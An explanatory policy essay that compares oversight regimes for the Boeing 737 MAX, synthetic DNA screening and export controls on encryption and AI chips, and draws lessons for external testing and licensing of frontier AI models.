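The FAA has relied for decades on private engineers to do some of its checking. It has too few specialists to examine every part of an aircraft, and the people who know a design best often work for the manufacturer. Under the system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. Around 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit for this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. Early in the MAX programme, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

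These employees had to look for faults in a product their employer was in a hurry to sell. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing had a countdown clock for the MAX, similar to the countdown screensavers at NASA before the Columbia accident.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency.

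In March 2016 Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6, and could do so at low speed. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. That month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. The pilot learned of it that November but did not tell them. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, but Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA.

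After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of a congressional committee concluded that Boeing "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. Boeing's admission supports the finding about the FAA.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

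On 29 October 2018 a new MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, software the pilots had never heard of, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded airlines of an existing emergency procedure but did not mention MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

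On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances and killed 157 people, which brought the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had done so.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two of the planes had crashed in less than five months.

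Boeing had strong reasons to avoid crashes. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. But a quick, cheap certification brought immediate benefits, while a crash seemed unlikely and Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would cope. A seller's long-term interest in safety is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, even in an industry where failures are public and very expensive.

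The layers also failed together because the same deadline and training goal influenced the design, the internal checks and the information that Boeing gave the FAA. Foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so they inherited its mistakes. They became an independent layer only when they grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA.

### The reform law and the door plug

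In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and face fines if they hide them. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and those employees can talk to the agency directly. The law bans managers from interfering with them and protects whistleblowers. The FAA can still delegate inspections to these employees, and the manufacturer still pays their salaries.

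The law also required new aircraft designs to have a modern crew-alerting system unless they were approved within two years. Two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were going to miss that deadline. Boeing's chief executive suggested in 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10, and that December Congress exempted both versions in return for some safety improvements. Boeing had a fair argument that pilots might be safer with the same alerts across all 737s. Even so, Congress had written the rule in response to 346 deaths, and it made an exception to fit Boeing's schedule before the rule had ever applied to a MAX.

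On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seat beside the hole was empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training and oversight, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's record-keeping.

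This was a manufacturing failure, whereas the MCAS disasters began with the design, but the FAA had again relied on Boeing's paperwork. The agency's head told senators that it had been too hands-off, with too many audits of documents and too few inspections. When the FAA examined MAX production more closely after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks.

The FAA reacted much faster than in 2019. It grounded 171 aircraft the day after the blowout and soon stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 a month. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Congress had banned this kind of interference in 2020.

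The FAA nevertheless began to loosen its controls that autumn. In 2019 it had taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it now let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. It also raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing entered 2026 under these terms, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for certification. The alternating weeks could be a useful test, since the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing approved with those its own inspectors approved.

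### Why aviation is still a model for AI

Despite the MAX, flying has become extraordinarily safe. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of death was one in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk therefore fell by a factor of

13,700,000 / 350,000 ≈ 39.

The later period includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the progress, so certification cannot explain all of it. Aviation also has controls that do not depend on the manufacturer. Crashes are impossible to hide, and the NTSB, which investigates them in the United States, does not certify or sell aircraft. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and each country can ban an aircraft from its airspace.

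This record helps explain why people who want binding rules for AI often point to the FAA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for American legislation. He argues that disclosure laws are no longer enough and that AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

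Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. Donald Rumsfeld made the same accusation against big chemical companies in 1997. The computing power threshold would exempt most small developers, but a new company trying to compete at the frontier would face the full cost of testing.

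Amodei himself thinks the comparison with aircraft may not last. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and that they would then need stricter rules. Aviation also became safe largely by investigating thousands of accidents, most of which killed no more than a few hundred people. AI may lack this advantage, since the industry could learn from small failures but not from a catastrophic first one. It would also have less time to learn, because AI companies release new models every few months, whereas Boeing took more than five years to get the MAX from board approval to certification.

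### Who selects, pays, re-checks and can stop

The evidence is clearest on who should choose the inspector. Inspectors in Gujarat and New York were lenient when those they inspected could take their business elsewhere, and Boeing chose the employees who certified its aircraft. The Gujarat reform suggests that an outside authority should assign the inspector. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where few organisations can test a frontier model and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

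Amodei's proposal leaves open whether a government agency or private bodies authorised by the government would run the tests. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed the second approach, known as regulatory markets, in 2019. In their version, companies choose among the licensed regulators. AI evaluators would then have the same incentive to be lenient as New York's garages, unless the government checked their work closely enough to make leniency a bad strategy.

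Who pays an inspector seems to matter less than who controls the money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who check an AI company should be neither paid by it nor answerable to it. But Gujarat's plants still pay for their audits, though they can no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. An AI company could likewise pay into a common fund at a rate it did not negotiate, as long as the rate covered the real cost of the work. A fee that is too low encourages auditors to skip the tests, as it did in Gujarat before the reform.

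Re-checking is the feature most often missing. A second team needs to repeat only some of the work. In Gujarat, back-checks on a fifth of the readings were enough, at least in combination with the other changes. The FAA had the right to verify the claims in Boeing's documents but rarely had the staff to do it. For an AI model, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests without warning. This would also help check the work of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and may come to share its assumptions.

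Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the product. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and only the plants with reason to fear a cutoff reduced their pollution. The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX but hesitated until other countries had acted. Its delay is a good argument for giving that power to more than one authority.

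Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as who has the power to ground an aircraft or block a model. Before certification, a manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA behaved as if it needed proof that the MAX was dangerous before grounding it. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model after finding that it posed an unacceptable risk, so the government would carry the burden even before release. A rule closer to aircraft certification would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough. That would be much more demanding, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that the most capable models are safe enough.

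## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes synthetic DNA can block a dangerous order by refusing to fill it, but no US law requires the company to check its orders. Many suppliers check anyway, at their own expense, while competing with others that do not. Some of the suppliers that check now want Congress to make it mandatory.

### What the companies sell and how they check it

DNA carries genetic instructions in a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. A researcher who needs a particular gene sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Suppliers also make RNA, a related molecule, to order, and policy documents call both nucleic acids. Laboratories use them to develop vaccines, drugs and crops.

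Very few orders for synthetic DNA could hurt anyone, and those that could are mostly for sequences that come from dangerous viruses and bacteria or that encode toxins. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of smallpox. Its genetic sequence is already public, so guarding the last known samples, which two laboratories hold, is no longer enough.

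*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as a control point because a sequence becomes a physical molecule only at this step, whether a person or an AI designed it. Synthesis is a choke point like uranium enrichment, but it has many more suppliers.

Screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. If either check raises a concern, an employee investigates and decides whether to fill the order. A match alone is not a reason to refuse, since a vaccine laboratory may well need a gene from a dangerous virus. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, admits that these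 decisions can be subjective. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks for standards that an auditor could check.

The two checks look for different things, so one may catch what the other misses. But the same company runs both, and a manager who wants faster deliveries can weaken both. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because a gene that a supplier should not have shipped can sit in a freezer for years.

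### What a careful supplier loses

Gammack writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. A customer who dislikes questions can take the order to a supplier that skips screening, just as a driver in New York can look for a lenient garage.

Falling gene prices make the problem worse. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays more or less fixed. Software can do most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to spend time on possible matches.

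Suppose that one order in 100 needs an hour of a specialist's time, at $100 an hour. Screening then adds an average of $1 to the cost of each order. If a typical order sells for $200 and earns a profit of 10% before screening, the check takes

$1 / $20 = 5%

of the profit. If competition cuts the price to $50 and the margin stays at 10%, it takes

$1 / $5 = 20%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a tolerable expense can become a serious one without any change in the screening itself.

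Cheaper screening software would help. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that keeps customers' sequences private. It suggests that governments might begin to regulate if doing so no longer put their own companies at a competitive disadvantage. Even with free software, though, companies would still have to pay employees to investigate flagged orders and would lose the revenue from orders they refused.

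### The consortium and its honour system

In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by mail order, which raised alarm about the new industry. The US government had no guidance specific to DNA suppliers. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, industry leaders responded in 2009 by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members adopt a common screening protocol. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The industry updated its standards in 2017 and the government revised its guidance in 2023, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

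*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case for voluntary industry guidelines, reinforced by government policy, rather than regulation. It argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when a technology is moving quickly. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had shown the weakness of this approach, because members could adopt the rules on paper without following them. Gammack calls the consortium's system useful but "largely an honor system".

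The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary body, but many small suppliers could still be outside it, because the figure measures capacity rather than the number of companies.

Those outsiders matter because competing suppliers do not work like the layers in Reason's model. A hazard has to get through every layer, whereas a buyer needs only one supplier to accept an order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to companies that screen, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order about

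0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of the time. Suppose a buyer tried three suppliers at random and their checks were independent. The chance that at least one would fill the order is

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%,

but the chance that at least one would catch it is

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%.

Meeting the targets would therefore protect the public much better if suppliers also reported the orders they refused. Monrad and her colleagues also propose that companies and governments limit what they disclose about which suppliers screen well, so that a bad actor cannot identify the weak ones.

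Sharing a reputation gives members another reason to want binding rules. Gammack writes that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, and a pandemic started with purchased DNA would probably bring harsh restrictions on the whole industry. The same kind of shared risk led nuclear utilities to create INPO, but the DNA industry's programme has had no regulator backing it.

In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. Support required little sacrifice from these AI executives, because the burden of screening falls on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, as ChinaTalk points out.

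The manufacturers would bear some of the burden, but those that already screen would lose little and would no longer have to compete with rivals that save money by not screening. DuPont supported an international limit on CFCs for a similar reason. Established companies might still favour requirements that only they can afford to meet, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks.

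### Two tests of screening

In 2024 researchers at MIT sent test orders for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The total does not show how many of the 36 never checked the order and how many checked but missed the problem. A legal duty to screen would address the missing checks, but fixing the failed ones would take better software and better-trained staff. No US law required any of the suppliers to screen the order, so they risked no penalty for filling it.

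A Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested only the screening software. The team used open-source AI programs to design variants of dangerous proteins, then ran the corresponding sequences through screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The tools could not reliably detect the variants. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team then worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to develop patches that greatly improved detection.

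The experiment took place entirely on computers, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would have been toxic. The team worked in secret for ten months and told the public only after suppliers had widely adopted the patches. Other researchers must now apply to a nonprofit for access to the sensitive data, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

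The weakness the study found is a potential common-cause failure. Most screening tools compare orders with known threats, so a sequence that one tool misses has a good chance of getting past the others. But companies could share the repair just as widely, and they cooperated on it fairly quickly. None stood to win customers by leaving the flaw in place, whereas a supplier can win orders from its rivals by asking customers fewer questions.

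Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that the patched tools largely held up, but warned that they may not hold up against better design software. Several members of the team work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They deserve credit for publishing unflattering results about such tools, but regular tests by a body with no commercial stake would be more reassuring.

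### Research money as leverage

Congress had not made screening compulsory, so the White House used its control over research grants to promote it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was issued on 29 April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. Gronvall had recommended such a condition in 2019, arguing that it would make screening a commercial advantage rather than a burden. A supplier that refused to screen would lose customers, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade.

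The advantage depended on suppliers believing that the rule would last. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that the order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. In October 2026, suppliers were approaching a deadline to start catching sequences by what they do, not just by what they resemble. The government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this, according to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026).

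The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes several changes:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same group |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own statement | Use of a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also run test attacks on services and suppliers |
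| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |

The NIST tests address the main weakness of the honour system, which is that suppliers might prefer a lenient screening service because it delays fewer orders, just as Gujarat's factories preferred lenient auditors. Direct reports to the FBI could also let officials connect suspicious orders placed with different suppliers.

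The penalties fall heavily on the buyer. A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check their own purchases, but the penalties don't affect a supplier with no federally funded customers.

Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relaying reporting by Science). NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, so a budget cut could weaken the standards, the verification and the test attacks at once. A future president could also replace this policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one.

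A law would be harder to undo. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, joined by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the bill covers every company selling to US customers and provides for audits and test attacks. The House also has a bipartisan bill. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and aim to pass a law early in the next Congress.

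### Suppliers in other countries

Dangerous orders can cross borders as easily as harmless ones. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory in the EU. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* lists Britain, the EU, the United States and New Zealand among those that have put forward guidance or legislation. The list does not include China, which has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk.

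The American market gives the United States some influence over suppliers elsewhere. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* put the US share of the global synthetic biology market at roughly 40%. Hopkins thinks conditions on access to this market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. This is plausible for a large Chinese exporter that sells to American universities, but much less so for a small company that sells only in its own country. The 2026 policy also puts no pressure on a foreign supplier whose American customers are all private.

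ChinaTalk therefore recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI, arguing that neither country has a strong reason to oppose it and that compliance is relatively easy to verify. Screening seems an easier subject than limits on AI models, because neither government would have to give up a military advantage or show its rival how its best systems work. But someone would still have to test the suppliers, and a government may not welcome foreign test orders that could embarrass its companies.

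### Whether benchtop machines remove the choke point

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence or asks what it is for. If such machines became cheap and capable, and worked without restrictions, screening by DNA suppliers would protect against very little.

Under the 2026 policy, a DNA synthesiser is meant to run a job only after a verified screening service authorises it. This moves the point of control from the companies that sell DNA to the smaller group that builds synthesisers. It could close a gap in screening, because every job would go through a check that no salesperson can waive. But the machine sits in the buyer's building, so the control has to withstand an owner who may want to bypass it. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to make the control unobtrusive, since laboratories buy these machines partly for speed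 and privacy.

Older machines are a harder problem. Gronvall points out that the new requirements apply only to new synthesisers, not the many already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. It also does not stop a privately funded laboratory from buying an unrestricted machine. A law that covered every manufacturer would prevent such purchases, but it would not affect existing machines unless it also paid or required owners to replace them.

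Someone could also make a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter existing DNA, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. AI companies' filters on biological requests add a layer of protection before anyone places an order, though people can get around them with open-source design tools. For now, benchtop machines have weakened the choke point without removing it. How much of it remains will depend partly on how many unrestricted machines manufacturers sell before October 2027, because a later rule for new models will not cover them.

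## Export controls on encryption and AI chips

DNA synthesisers already in laboratories can't easily be recalled, and software is even harder to contain because anyone with one copy can make more. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but it had largely given up by 2000. Since 2022 it has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These chips are easier to contain than software because they can't be copied over the internet and very few companies can make them, but the US government, which controls the exports, has also begun to take a share of the sales.

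### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use it to protect payments, and armies and criminals use it to hide their plans. In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and had an interest in foreigners using weak encryption.

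In practice, companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Someone trying to guess such a key faces

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the number. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

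The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Its Clipper chip would give telephones strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone whose key the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to evade the government's access. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, but the checksum protecting it was only 16 bits long, so a user could produce a fake block that passed the check after about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. Hardly anyone bought the devices.

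Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without any company selling it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for possibly exporting it illegally, then dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The government restricted the export of code on a disk but not on paper, so a reader overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

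Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had written. He argued that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the result two to one. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the court never settled the question.

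### Why the encryption controls gave way

Software companies argued that foreign rivals would take any market they had to leave. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. An export ban therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers who wanted it. One industry group, which had reason to choose a high figure, put the possible loss at $60 billion by 2000.

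In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a successor to Clipper that would still let investigators obtain keys. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and lifted controls on most published source code.

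Encryption software had no single source that export controls could cut off. The US government could punish an American exporter, but not a programmer in Finland or someone who had already downloaded PGP. Common rules among governments had helped restrain sales of nuclear plants, but they were of little use against encryption software, because one person with a computer could supply it.

Many security researchers think this failure was fortunate. Strong encryption now protects online payments, medical records and phones, and thieves could also have broken any encryption weak enough for the NSA to break. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export keys of the 1990s. Strong encryption does hide serious crimes, as police forces complain, but the controls left ordinary users less safe for years while determined foreigners evaded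 them.

### Why AI chips look easier to control

Companies train frontier AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is its main rival in selling such chips to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines TSMC needs to print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The chips also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from three companies in South Korea and the United States.

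According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, 24% from Europe and 24% from Japan, so a few allied governments can together restrict 89% of the industry. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools or software. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

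Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP on a home computer, but a rival needs years and tens of billions of dollars to build an advanced chip factory. Finished chips are still easy to smuggle because they are small and valuable, and customers can use them over the internet from another country.

### Thresholds and redesigned chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that reached two thresholds at once. One was for calculation speed and the other for how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. BIS measures calculation speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores

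624 × 8 = 4,992,

just above the limit of 4,800. Its link speed of 600 gigabytes a second also reached the second limit. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, left the calculation speed alone and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with its newer and much faster H100, which became the H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in roughly a year.

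BIS dropped the test of link speed in October 2023 and added several lower limits on calculation, one of them at 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored

296 × 8 = 2,368.

The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, but a lot of fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for running models rather than training them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

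These sales were legal. Nvidia had good engineers and a large market to gain, so any limit on one property of a chip encouraged it to increase the others as much as possible. BIS took a year to close the first gap and 18 months to restrict the H20.

### Smuggled chips

In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips, but in the indictment prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China. In another case, press investigators found that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Megaspeed says it obeys the law.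 Epoch AI also lists much smaller cases, such as that of a college student with six chips.

A smuggler can resell chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $100 million order could yield a gross profit of $50 million to $100 million. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so enforcement is left to the exporting side. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations.

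Epoch AI estimated the computing power of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the known cases and scaled up the sum, assuming that perhaps a quarter of cases are detected. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their typical sales. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s) by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because the detection rate is a guess.

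### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned that it might have to write off $5.5 billion. The administration relented in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and H20 sales did not return to their former level.

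President Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced an agreement with President Xi Jinping to allow sales of the H200, with the US government taking 25% (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). The H200 has more than six times the arithmetic power of the H20. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions included third-party testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*, 2026).

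The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States. Because of this detour, the Chinese government reportedly worried that the chips might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent got all 150,000 chips it requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports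 to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Few of these chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing held them back to favour Chinese suppliers. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Around 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

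### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing any. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre that rented computing time to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

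BIS restricted this practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American-owned company receives them and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

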